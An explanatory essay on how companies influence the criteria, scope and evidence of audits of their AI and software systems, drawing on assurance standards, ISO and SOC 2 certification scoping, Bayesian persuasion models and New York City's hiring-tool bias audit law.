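# When the Audited Party Sets the Terms of Its Own Audit

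## What does an audit check, and what does it check against?

An audit is an examination in which one party compares an organisation's systems, conduct or claims with a standard and reports the result to people who cannot easily check for themselves. Accountants have long audited companies' financial statements against detailed accounting rules. Auditors now also examine environmental reports, information security, online platforms and artificial intelligence (AI). These newer fields often have no agreed standard, so the organisation under audit frequently supplies one.

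Suppose a company's policy requires its customer-service chatbot to reply within ten seconds and resolve at least 90% of complaints. The policy counts a complaint as resolved if the customer sends no further message for 24 hours. An outside firm recalculates both figures from the logs, finds that 93% of complaints meet the definition, and reports that the company met both requirements. The report is true, but it counts a complaint as resolved even when the customer gave up. Critics use the term "audit washing" for presenting a weak or narrow audit as proof that nothing is wrong, but nobody here need have acted in bad faith. Whoever wrote the policy may have picked the measure that was easiest to log.

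### The parties and the parts of an audit

Accountants have the most detailed vocabulary for audits. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), sets out the profession's general international rules for auditing anything other than past financial results. Accountants call this work an "assurance engagement" and keep the word "audit" for financial statements, a distinction that writers on AI rarely make.

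An audit involves three parties, which have to be separate. The audited party answers for whatever is being examined, the auditor examines it, and the readers (accountants say "intended users") rely on the report. In the chatbot's case, the readers might be customers or businesses thinking of buying the software. Under IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025), which covers audits of sustainability reports, an auditor cannot also prepare the information, and a company cannot be the intended reader of its own report. Someone also has to hire the auditor and agree the terms of the work. This can be a legislature or the readers themselves, but for a sustainability report it is usually the company.

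The subject matter is what is being audited, here the chatbot's handling of complaints. The scope is how much of it the audit covers, in terms of systems, sites, duties, risks and time period. The audit criteria are the rules, definitions, metrics and thresholds the auditor uses to judge whatever is in scope. An audit standard is a written document that sets these criteria for many audits. Evidence is what the auditor gathers, such as logs, records and interviews. In the conclusion, the auditor states how the evidence compares with the criteria.

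The IAASB uses customer satisfaction to illustrate how much the result depends on the criteria. One company might measure it by counting the complaints it resolved "to the acknowledged satisfaction of the customer", while another might count repeat purchases in the three months after the first purchase. The two companies can get different answers.

Finally, the level of assurance is how much confidence the conclusion should give its readers. For "reasonable" assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state a positive opinion. For "limited" assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only whether anything they found suggests a material error. Limited assurance ranges from just above the point at which the audit raises readers' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential" to just below reasonable assurance. Neither level makes up for a bad criterion, and under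 the IAASB's rules, criteria that are unsuitable for one level are unsuitable for the other. Even if the chatbot's auditor read every log the company holds and became almost certain of the 93%, that figure would still include the customers who gave up.

### Who does the checking

In a self-assessment, the audited party checks itself. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a field scan of people who audit algorithms, gives the example of Amazon, which abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. In a commissioned audit, the company chooses and pays an outside firm. Pymetrics and HireVue, which sell software for screening job candidates, both did this. Pymetrics had academic researchers examine its code and test it on deliberately biased data. HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA, which read documents and interviewed people inside and outside the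 company.

An uninvited audit needs no permission from the company. ProPublica journalists, for example, analysed a score that purported to predict reoffending, and showed that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. An audit by a public authority differs from all of these because it is backed by law. As the IAASB notes, legislation can appoint the auditor, grant access to records, and require the auditor to report directly to a minister, the legislature or the public if the audited party tries to limit the scope.

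Companies and researchers use the labels for these arrangements differently. *Who Audits the Auditors?* calls an audit by a contractor "second-party" and reserves "third-party" for auditors with no contractual tie to the company. pymetrics marketed its audit as third-party, although it had paid for the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Researchers objected in an open letter. Critics of HireVue complained that it misrepresented its audit results and required a non-disclosure agreement to see the final report.

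Auditors who are freer to choose their criteria tend to have less access. In the scan's survey, 58% of commissioned auditors and 50% of uninvited ones lacked the data or technical access they needed, compared with none of the in-house auditors. The groups were very small (12 in-house auditors, 16 commissioned and 11 uninvited), so only the direction of the difference deserves much weight. For example, an uninvited auditor can decide that a complaint is resolved when the customer says so, but may have no access to the complaints.

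### The test of suitable criteria

Under ISAE 3000, an auditor must decide whether the criteria are suitable before accepting the work. Suitable criteria have five characteristics. They are relevant if the resulting information helps readers make decisions, and complete if they leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions. They are reliable if different auditors would get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. They are neutral if the resulting information is free from bias, and understandable if readers can follow it.

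The 24-hour rule is reliable, since any two auditors with the same logs would arrive at 93%, and anybody can understand it. But it isn't neutral, since every customer who walks away improves the score, and it isn't complete, since it doesn't count whether the customer got help. Reliability is the easiest of the five qualities to demonstrate, and it can make a criterion look better than it is.

The IAASB has also issued non-binding guidance on applying the standard to sustainability and similar reports. New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) publishes it as *Non-Authoritative Guidance on Applying ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, which includes worked examples. In one, a company reports on a staff survey. The reporting criteria are not neutral if they let the company publish only its best results, and the wording of the questions may also need to be set in advance. In another, a maker of mobile-network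 equipment has had to halt production over health concerns, but its existing masts, many near large cities, remain switched on. Criteria that allow its sustainability report to omit this are unlikely to be complete.

The work must also have a "rational purpose", and under the IAASB's 2025 guide it has none if the scope leaves out the topics that matter most to readers. Picking only the parts that are easy to check or that flatter the company is generally inappropriate. A narrow scope can still be legitimate if it covers the company's problems. The guide gives the example of a water company that faces complaints about its drinking water and an investigation into its wastewater, and asks for an audit of those two matters alone.

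An auditor who finds the criteria unsuitable and cannot get them changed must turn down the work unless the law requires it. If the auditor discovers the problem after accepting the work, they must consider withdrawing. If they continue, they must qualify their conclusion, give an adverse one, or decline to give one.

### When the audited party wrote the criteria

ISAE 3000 does not forbid a company from writing the criteria for its own audit. The standard lists several possible sources of criteria, including law, recognised expert bodies and criteria designed for a single audit. An auditor may presume that criteria are suitable if they come from legislation, or from a recognised body that followed a transparent process and considered the readers' needs. The auditor may not presume this of criteria that a company wrote for itself, so those need more checking. They are unsuitable if they produce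 a report that misleads its intended readers.

For the extra checking, the IAASB's 2025 guide suggests asking management why it needed its own criteria, how it developed them, and whether it identified what readers need. The XRB text also warns of the "inherent risk of management bias" and calls for particular care over neutrality. Company-written criteria are more likely to be relevant if readers had a direct say in them. If a company changes its criteria arbitrarily from year to year and unfavourable results drop out, the criteria are not neutral. If the company alters an established standard in a way that departs from common practice in its sector, the auditor should treat the change as a possible sign of bias.

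These rules are sensible, but they have weaknesses. The questions go to management, which wrote the criteria. The IAASB thinks it desirable that the readers "or the engaging party" acknowledge that specially written criteria suit the readers' purposes. The engaging party is whoever hired the auditor, so if the company did, it can vouch for its own criteria on its readers' behalf. An audit report must identify the criteria and warn readers if they serve a special purpose. But the auditor decides whether to add that they come from neither law nor a recognised expert body, and there is no general duty to disclose how a company developed them. The IAASB lists who selected the criteria among several things an auditor may weigh, and considers a rational purpose more likely if the readers took part, but the safeguard still depends on the professional judgement of an auditor whose client wrote the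 criteria.

Company-written criteria are nonetheless ordinary, and often there is little choice. ICAEW, the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, tells its members that a law is too vague to audit against if two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as properly prepared under it. Management then has to write down how it has applied the law to its own business and why, and this "basis of preparation" becomes part of the criteria. ICAEW considers even ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, unsuitable on its own, because somebody must first turn it into control objectives specific to the organisation. ICAEW's examples of criteria include "internally developed" ones for anti-bribery procedures, control over client assets, compliance with regulations and much else.

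Criteria set by an outside body can also be poor. In one of the XRB examples, a health regulator follows a transparent process and then requires hospitals to report the percentage of patients who received "an appropriate care package" within seven days of discharge. It has not defined "appropriate", "care package" or "discharge". Each hospital would have to define those terms itself, so the audited parties would again be setting the criteria, even though no one had decided that they should.

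### An independent auditor is not an independent standard

When accountants speak of independence, they mean the auditor's. The professional code on which ISAE 3000 relies calls for independence of mind and independence in appearance. The IAASB lists twelve matters that the code addresses, including shareholdings, loans, family ties, gifts, fees and long association with the client. The list does not include who wrote the criteria, which comes up separately, under suitability. An auditor can therefore meet the code's requirements on all twelve matters while applying the client's own definitions.

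In the chatbot example, the auditor can be independent even though the criterion is not. The outside firm may own no shares in the company, earn only a trivial share of its income from it and have no friends there, but it still checks against the company's own 24-hour rule. Now suppose instead that a consumer regulator has ruled that a complaint is resolved only when the customer confirms it, and the company's own staff do the counting. The staff might fudge the count, but readers would at least know what the figure was supposed to mean. Readers can trust the outside firm's count, but the company has defined what is being counted, and stricter rules on auditors' fees would not change that.

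Some writers on AI use "independence" more broadly. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, places assessments on two scales, breadth and independence. Breadth runs from open exploration of possible harms, through a fixed list of harms and then a single harm, to a single harm measured with a defined benchmark or requirement. Independence depends on whether the developer or deployer controls which systems the assessors examine, what questions they may ask and what they disclose. The chatbot's outside firm is less independent by that test than its shareholdings suggest.

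An audit's specificity and independence can vary somewhat separately, and Bogen holds that a very specific check can yield useful findings even when the developer runs it. In her account, specific checks are also good at getting people to act, because they can trigger a required repair or decide whether a product reaches the market. These consequences make it important who picked the benchmark. A badly chosen question determines the result of a single pass-or-fail test, but is only one of many in a broad exploration.

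### How settled are criteria for AI?

Algorithmic auditing had hardly any settled standards in 2022. *Who Audits the Auditors?* identified 438 people at 189 organisations involved in the field, collected 152 survey responses and interviewed leading figures. Of the respondents, 56 had worked on an audit. Only 7% of auditors said they used a standardised framework and set of tools. Most had built their own, often for a single use. An internal audit lead at a social media company told the interviewers that "there are literally no standards."

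Reid Blackman, who ran the consultancy Virtue, pointed out that a system cannot satisfy all of the several statistical definitions of fairness at once, so somebody has to make an ethical choice about which to apply. Better tools would not remove the need for that choice. Outsiders could seldom see how auditors had made such choices. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, only seven supplied any documentation. The survey leaned heavily towards the United States, and the 7% figure shows how much room auditors and clients had to write their own frameworks, but not which of them wrote the home-made ones.

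The literature on AI auditing has grown a good deal since, but it has not converged. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and kept the 58 on audits of system integration, meaning how an AI system's parts work together and with their surroundings. Those 58 documents listed 33 different qualities to assess, about seven each on average, and one listed 18. Technical performance was the most common, at 69%, followed by transparency at 57%. Nearly two-thirds of the documents proposed or sketched an audit method instead of applying an existing one. Fewer than half used the word "auditor", and most of those did not indicate what position or qualifications the auditor should have.

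Auditors can use the same words but check against different criteria. One document that Davis and colleagues reviewed used "trust" to cover six other qualities, from fairness to security. Another was presented as an audit of AI systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, but its criteria were narrower than that, covering only the accuracy of the underlying models. The reviewers compare this with aircraft, where integration audits are mandatory, outside auditors work to a written standard, and whole-system tests are needed to find faults that arise at that level.

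The review cannot establish that AI now lacks usable standards. Its search dates from November 2024, it left out the standards of the two big technical bodies, ISO and IEEE, and it covers writing about one kind of audit, which may differ from what auditors do. But an auditor may presume that criteria are suitable only where law or a recognised body has supplied them. For much of what these 58 documents propose to assess, the auditor would have to judge the criteria afresh each time, and the client would be the most convenient person to ask.

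## How can a company shape an audit's verdict without deceiving the auditor?

The chatbot company's definition of a resolved complaint was enough to count customers who gave up as successes. Most audits involve many more such choices, and a company makes some of them before it hires an auditor. It can make them all openly and answer all the auditor's questions truthfully.

The result can still be audit washing. In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Goodman and Trehu compare it to greenwashing, in which a company claims environmental credit for trivial steps. They warn that at worst, an inadequate audit excuses the harms it should have exposed.

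### Eight points of influence

A company can first decide that a rule does not apply to it. If a law requires audits only of software that makes "important" decisions, the chatbot's owner can conclude that handling complaints is not important. New York City's law on hiring software leaves a similar judgement to employers. A company that decides against an audit produces no report, so outsiders may never learn that it made a choice.

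A company can also choose which system, site or country to put forward, so that even a harsh report by independent auditors can leave readers knowing nothing about the rest of the company. In 2018, under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, and the lawyer Megan Cacace. Their final report, published in July 2020, was harsh, and described some of the company's decisions about President Trump's posts as "significant setbacks for civil rights". But the auditors looked only at the United States, at a time when Facebook's human rights record elsewhere was under heavy scrutiny. Human rights groups accused Facebook executives of delaying and narrowing a separate assessment of India.

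Technology laws also tend to use terms that someone must define before an auditor can check anything. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill reintroduced in the US Congress in 2022, would have made companies evaluate "any differential performance" of their software by race, sex, age and other traits. A lender could have compared how often its software approved each group, or how often it wrongly rejected people in each group who would have repaid. The two comparisons can give opposite results, and the lender would have chosen which one to use. Large platforms have similarly supplied their own definitions under Europe's Digital Services Act (DSA).

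A company can also be audited against its own policy. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to get an outside assessment of its privacy programme. The assessor checks whether the company meets its own goals, not an outside standard. The German Marshall Fund paper cites work by Chris Hoofnagle showing that success in these assessments has little to do with successful privacy practices. Google submitted an assessment suggesting perfect compliance for a period in which several courts ruled against it, some in cases that suggested it had broken federal wiretapping laws. The assessment and the rulings could both be right, because a company can follow its privacy policy fully and still break a law that the policy does not mention.

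Even when everyone agrees on the goal, the company may choose the metric and threshold after looking at its data. Suppose the chatbot company's logs show that 93% of complainants send no further message for 24 hours, but only 84% send none for three days. If the target is 90%, the company can pass without altering its logs by choosing a one-day rule instead of a three-day rule.

How much a company's choice of audit method matters depends on what the law already specifies. A 2021 bill in Washington, DC would have required businesses to audit their algorithms every year for disparate impact (a disproportionate effect on a protected group), but let them choose the method. Goodman and Trehu think self-audits might have been enough there, because civil rights law is clear about what counts as discrimination and businesses would have had to report their methods to the attorney general. They expect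 self-audits to work differently where people understand the harms less well.

The company can also limit the evidence the auditor sees. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), known as ISO/IEC 42006, governs firms that certify how companies manage AI. Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client needs to withhold anything as confidential, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its safeguards work. The certifier then decides whether it can still do an adequate audit. If it cannot, the audit must wait until the client grants access. The client therefore proposes the limits, and a certifier that rejects them risks losing the fee.

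Choosing the auditor can mean choosing the method. Deloitte, one of the firms preparing to carry out DSA audits, pointed out that the Act did not set a methodology and that "firms and their chosen auditors" would need to work one out. A company can then look for an auditor whose approach suits it. Afterwards, it may control who reads the report, as HireVue did with its non-disclosure agreement. Such agreements can also prevent anyone from comparing results across companies.

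Finally, a company can sit on the committee that writes the standard, as some do for the standards behind the EU's AI Act. This takes longer, but a definition agreed in committee can apply to every company's audit. Auditors also scrutinise it less than a client's own wording, because the IAASB lets them presume that a recognised body's criteria are suitable.

An auditor's integrity helps more at some of these points than at others. A conscientious auditor can object to a misleading scope, a definition that favors the company or a gap in the evidence, but can do little about a weak standard that a committee has already approved. If a company decides it needs no audit, the auditor has no chance to object at all.

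### How a company draws the boundary of a certificate

Business customers often ask software suppliers for proof of an outside audit. A supplier might show a certificate to ISO/IEC 27001, for information security, or ISO/IEC 42001, for the management of AI. It might instead offer a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on a service provider's controls using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). In each case, the supplier has a large say in how much of the company the auditor examines.

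Suppose the chatbot company wants a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology – Artificial intelligence – Management system* (2023), which covers the policies, responsibilities and processes an organisation uses to manage AI. The company must first "determine the boundaries and applicability" of its management system. It must consider what customers, regulators and others require, but it decides which of those requirements the system will address. If it places only one part of itself inside the boundary, the standard treats that part as the organisation and whoever runs it as "top management". The AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* confirms that the organisation could be a single department, and that a new company may be able to qualify before it is fully operating.

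The company could therefore draw the boundary around the team that runs its internal search tool and leave out the complaints chatbot. It also sets the criteria for acceptable risks inside that boundary. It then considers the controls listed in the standard's annex and writes a "statement of applicability", which records the controls it needs and justifies including or excluding each one. These requirements constrain the company, because the statement must reflect every risk it has identified and an auditor can challenge a weak justification. But they don't require anyone to examine the chatbot, which is outside the boundary.

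The rules for certifiers help a careful customer. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier may not advise its clients on managing AI or carry out their internal audits. The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, and must make clear that the company may not use the certificate to label products or services. A customer can work out a good deal about what the auditor covered by obtaining both documents, but not by seeing only "ISO 42001 certified" on a website.

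Marketing can make a certificate seem to cover more than the audit did. BSI (2025), a large certifier, tells prospective clients that certification signals adherence to "the highest standards of ethical and responsible AI use". That is a generous description of an audit of management processes, possibly in only one department. The AIQI Consortium explains that ISO/IEC 42001 is mainly about organisational practices, whereas the EU's AI Act targets individual systems, so a company can follow its procedures and still release a bad chatbot.

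ISO/IEC 27001 gives the company a similar choice, but over information assets instead of AI systems. BSI warns certificate holders that their scope "does not automatically extend to AI governance", so a company that wants both covered needs a separate scope statement for each.

According to the *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a SOC 2 auditor generally examines one or more of a company's systems, and the company may be a segment of a larger one. The AICPA has five categories of criteria: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every audit covers security, and the client chooses which of the others to add. The audit firm Sensiba presents this choice as an attraction in *Choosing the Right Trust Services Criteria for Your SOC 2 Audit*, telling readers that "you get to define the scope". The auditor then uses the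 AICPA's criteria to judge whether the company's controls give reasonable assurance that it met its own service commitments and system requirements, so the company sets part of the standard it is judged against.

The company may also "carve out" its subcontractors, such as the firm that hosts its servers. Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* explains that the company must still describe what the subcontractor does and what kinds of controls it expects there, but the auditor does not examine those controls. The AICPA has a broader alternative, SOC for Cybersecurity, which generally covers a whole organisation and includes controls that outsiders operate for it. Anyone may read that report, while SOC 2 reports are only for people who already understand the system and its risks.

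OpenAI's public pages show what a customer sees of all this. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* states that "Our products are covered in our SOC 2 Type 2 report". "Type 2" means that the auditor tested how controls worked over a period, not just their design. The latest report runs from July 2025 to June 2026. It covers four of the five categories and omits processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. The portal's sentence about coverage has no qualification, but the portal refers readers to another page, OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), for the products in scope. That page lists eight enterprise products, including ChatGPT Enterprise, the developer platform and the coding assistant Codex, and two versions for government. Two of the eight are in scope for only two of the three audit programmes shown. The page does not list the free and Plus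 versions of ChatGPT, which individuals use.

None of this is deceptive. OpenAI publishes the list and explains what a blank cell means, and business customers are the ones who usually ask for such reports. Anthropic likewise lists its ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and SOC 2 credentials on a page about its commercial products, and directs consumer users to a different page. But someone who read only the opening of OpenAI's portal could easily suppose that the audit covered their personal ChatGPT account. SOC 2 is about controls over a service, but they could also suppose that the auditor had checked whether the model's answers were accurate or safe.

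Another mistake is to count every listing as an outside audit. *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2024) lists OpenAI at Level 1, which is a self-assessment. In *Trust Portal compliance certifications*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer asked whether all the certifications applied to all the products. Readers could settle much of this by checking the SOC 2 report, but they need an account to open it.

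### How company procedures come to define the law

A vague law lets companies choose their own criteria for compliance. In *Working Law*, the sociologist Lauren Edelman (2016) argued that these choices can then change what the law means in practice, because courts end up taking their idea of compliance from the organisations that the law is supposed to govern. She called this "legal endogeneity" and drew the theory from the history of American civil rights law in the workplace.

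The process begins with a law that forbids discrimination without specifying what employers must do to comply. Employers respond with visible measures such as a written policy, an equal opportunity office or a grievance procedure. Personnel managers and lawyers recommend the same measures to other employers, until having them is enough for an employer to be considered responsible. Managers also reinterpret the law's aims as ordinary management problems, so they may treat a discrimination complaint as a personality clash. When someone sues, the employer presents its policy and procedure. Judges and regulators increasingly accept the existence of these measures as evidence of compliance without looking hard at whether they work, so employers have in effect written the test that the law applies to them.

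Unlike lobbying, this happens after a law passes, and no employer has to plan it. Edelman calls such procedures "symbolic structures", but her theory doesn't imply that they are all useless. A symbolic grievance office might still resolve grievances, though it is a mistake to treat its existence as proof that it does. Researchers are still studying when such structures are effective.

Edelman wrote about employers and courts, so her theory applies to AI audits only by analogy, but the analogy is fairly close. The theory gives most weight to ambiguous law, the lack of clear measures of outcomes, and professionals who interpret the law for organisations, and AI auditing has all three. An auditor can much more easily confirm that a company has a risk committee than find out whether the committee has prevented any harm. If the auditor then uses the same checklist for the next client, and a regulator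 later adopts it as good practice, every company will be judged against the first client's procedure.

### An honest test that favours the seller

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how much a party can gain purely by designing the test. Their example is a prosecutor who chooses an investigation to put before a judge, but the numbers apply equally to a company selling AI systems.

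Suppose 30% of systems are safe. The seller and the buyer both know this, but neither knows whether a given system is safe. The buyer will accept a system if the chance that it is safe is at least 50%. Without a test, the chance is 30%, so the buyer rejects every system. If the seller commissions a test that is always accurate, the buyer accepts the 30% that are safe.

The seller can do better with a more lenient test. It should pass every safe system, because failing one only loses a sale. It should also pass as many unsafe systems as it can before a pass stops being persuasive. If *q* is the share of unsafe systems that pass, then by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that a passing system is safe is

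0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*).

This is 50% when *q* is 3/7 (about 43%). Of every 100 systems, all 30 safe ones pass, and so do 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. The buyer accepts 60 systems, half of them unsafe.

| For every 100 systems | Accepted | Unsafe among those accepted | Correct decisions by the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Fully revealing test | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Seller's best test | 60 | 30 | 70 |

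The buyer knows exactly how the test works, knows that the seller designed it to maximise sales, and is told every result truthfully. Accepting after a pass is still reasonable, since a pass means a 50% chance of safety. The seller makes twice as many sales as it would with the revealing test, but the buyer makes no more correct decisions than with no test.

The more confidence the buyer demands, the fewer systems the seller can get accepted. If the buyer would say no without a test, the largest share the seller can get accepted is the share of safe systems divided by the confidence the buyer demands, here 30/50, or 60%. A buyer who demanded 90% confidence would accept at most a third of systems, and the seller's test could pass only one in 21 unsafe systems. If 60% of systems were safe, a buyer who demanded 50% confidence would accept without any test, and the seller would have no reason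 to offer an informative one.

Real sellers will seldom reach the ideal 60%, because designing the 3/7 test requires knowing what share of systems is safe. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) drops the assumption that they know this. Its prosecutor knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants, which could happen with as few as 20% of them guilty. But real buyers may not know how the test works. A buyer who wrongly believed that it always revealed the truth would accept anything that passed, so the seller could pass all 100 systems. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that if the buyer understands the test, no other way of communicating would get the seller more than 60%.

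In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a later extension of Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, a country's leader designs a central bank's official report to attract investment. With some probability the bank issues that report faithfully, and otherwise it publishes whatever the leader wants. If the bank is completely trustworthy, the problem is the same as in the original model. An incorruptible auditor would therefore leave the seller's 60% unchanged, because the advantage comes from the test itself.

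### Publishing only the tests that went well

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the prosecutor must report the full outcome of the investigation. A company that runs its own tests may not have to. Suppose a safe system passes every test, while an unsafe one has a 20% chance of passing each time. The company runs five independent tests and publishes one that the system passed. An unsafe system fails all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the company has a pass to publish about 67% of the time.

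If 30% of systems are safe, a buyer who thinks there was only one test would calculate that a pass means a 68% chance of safety. The true figure is 39%, below the 50% needed for acceptance. The auditor might confirm every detail of the published test and never hear about the others.

The calculation assumes the five results are independent. Tests of the same system often share blind spots. When they do, repeating them helps the seller less, and the chance of at least one pass is between 20% and 67%.

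Selective reporting is easier to prevent than a lenient test because the single pass would no longer persuade a buyer who knew about all five attempts. Major medical journals will consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone, which makes a missing result easy to notice. But registration would not stop a seller from registering the 3/7 test and faithfully reporting the result.

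### Would a sceptical reader see through it?

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers in 1981, studied sellers who must tell the truth but can leave things out. They concluded that leaving things out may gain the seller nothing. Frechette (2017) contrasts these "disclosure" models with Bayesian persuasion. In the disclosure models, buyers can verify what a seller tells them, but the seller does not commit in advance to what it will reveal.

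Four hypothetical suppliers have systems that would score 90, 70, 50 and 30 in an audit. Each supplier knows its own score, and buyers pay according to the score they expect. If all four keep quiet, buyers expect the average, 60, so the supplier with 90 publishes its score. Buyers now expect an average of 50 from the remaining three, so the supplier with 70 publishes. That lowers the expectation to 40, and the supplier with 50 publishes too. Buyers can then infer that the last supplier has the lowest score. By the same reasoning, customers who see a certificate for the internal search tool should assume that the chatbot would have failed, so the company would gain nothing by narrowing the audit's scope.

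The argument holds only if readers notice what is missing, which is hard when the scope is on a separate page or the report is behind a login. Readers must also know that the company has something to reveal, but from outside, a company that has never tested its chatbot looks the same as one that tested it and disliked the result. If an audit is expensive, companies with good products will skip it for budgetary reasons, and companies with bad products can go unnoticed among them. And when each company uses its own definitions, readers may be unable to tell which disclosure is better.

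Readers also have to be able to act on their suspicions. A corporate buyer with a security team can ask for the statement of applicability and take its business elsewhere. A customer with a complaint has to use whichever chatbot the company installed and may never see a certificate. The disclosure argument is therefore strongest for large contracts between businesses and weakest for the members of the public whom many AI audits are meant to protect.

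The seller would still benefit from the lenient test even if the buyer were perfectly sceptical. Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider a seller who sees the result privately and may conceal it, but not falsify it. Provided the buyer knows which test the seller chose, the possible outcomes are the same as when the seller must disclose everything. The buyer's scepticism leads the seller to disclose hidden results, much as Grossman and Milgrom's argument would suggest, but the buyer still accepts 60 systems, 30 of them unsafe. The seller chose the test without knowing whether this system was safe, so the choice reveals nothing about its safety, and the seller has no more precise result to hide.

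## What happened when New York employers decided whether a bias audit applied to them?

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require employers to commission bias audits of their hiring software, but it let them decide whether their software needed one. Few have published an audit, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether the others are breaking the law.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score, classify or make recommendations about candidates. It covers the software only if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. An employer with such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.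 Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Most employers lease these tools from vendors, but the employer is responsible for meeting the requirements.

### How the definition narrowed

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, had to decide what "substantially assist or replace" meant. Under its first draft, in September 2022, a tool met that description if the employer relied on its output alone, gave that output more weight than any other criterion, or used it to "overrule or modify" a conclusion reached some other way.

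This was already narrower than the ordinary meaning of "substantially assist". A tool could count for 40% of a hiring decision and still fall outside the second case if an interview counted for 60%. In comments that DCWP collected in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), the New York Civil Liberties Union pointed out that an employer could use two equally weighted tools and not have to audit either.

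In its *Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked DCWP to narrow the definition further by deleting the third case or, failing that, the words "or modify", and by exempting automated searches of résumés. DCWP left "or modify" out of its second draft, published in the *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), and explained that it had changed the definition "to ensure it is focused". The Chamber then asked DCWP to drop the second and third cases, which would have limited the definition to tools that employers relied on without considering any other factors. DCWP refused, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) keeps all three cases, still without "or modify".

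The Chamber therefore got little beyond the deletion of two words. Its letter may not have caused that deletion, since DCWP credited employers, law firms, developers and advocacy groups as a group without explaining whose comment led to which edit. DCWP had also written the narrow first draft before inviting these comments.

In DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, several commenters predicted what employers would do with the new wording. Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, expected them to describe every tool as one part of a holistic review. The Center for Democracy & Technology thought they could call a tool's outputs "recommendations" and let staff rubber-stamp them. BABL AI, an audit firm, said that in its experience employers very rarely used tools in any of the three ways. It had a commercial interest in a broader law,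 but it gave a specific description of the products, in which recruiters typically see a score next to a candidate's profile and other information. The employer can therefore always argue that the score was not the main factor.

Employers also had a reasonable complaint. The law firm Seyfarth, in *Comments Regarding Proposed Rules to the Use of Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), argued that vague terms left employers guessing under threat of heavy penalties. ADP, which supplies payroll and hiring software, welcomed the three cases because they kept "supplemental uses" of machine learning out of the law. But a definition can be clear without being narrow. The one DCWP chose depends on how much weight a recruiter gives a score, which few outsiders can observe.

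DCWP was stricter about who may do an audit than about which tools need one. Its first draft would have allowed an employer's or vendor's own staff to do the audit if they had not worked on the tool. The final rule bars anyone who works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or has a direct or material financial interest in either. ADP and the Chamber both asked DCWP to restore the earlier wording, but it did not.

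### What the auditor calculates

The main figure in a New York bias audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. In DCWP's example, a tool selects 44% of Black applicants and 52% of white applicants, the most selected group, so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the overall median instead of the selection rate. The auditor must calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.

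The law sets no pass mark. American employers usually use the "four-fifths rule", under which a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look for discrimination, though not proof of it. The 0.8 threshold has no deep justification. Jiahao Chen, who runs an algorithm-auditing consultancy, told DCWP that it was a compromise at a 1971 meeting of a California commission between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. Fred Oswald of Rice University added that selection rates of 1.5% and 2% fail the test, while 76% and 95% pass.

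Local Law 144 does not adopt even this benchmark. In one of DCWP's worked examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer that published that figure would have met the audit requirement, but it could still face a claim under other discrimination laws.

The required calculations leave out age and disability. An auditor may also exclude from the ratios any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, although the summary must still give the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. The auditor doesn't have to check whether the tool picks people who can do the job. Parity, another audit firm, pointed out that a tool that chose people at random could look fair, because it would reject every group at about the same rate.

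These are minimum requirements, and an auditor can go further. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which uses the New York law as its case study, notes that the rule also leaves the auditor to work out how to get access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. But the employer or vendor pays for the audit. Parity, which had been doing more thorough audits before DCWP published its draft, expected clients to have less reason to buy them.

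### How pooling can hide a disparity

DCWP's rule requires separate figures by sex and race, but not by job or by employer. A vendor can give the auditor data from many employers at once. An employer may rely on the resulting audit only if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool.

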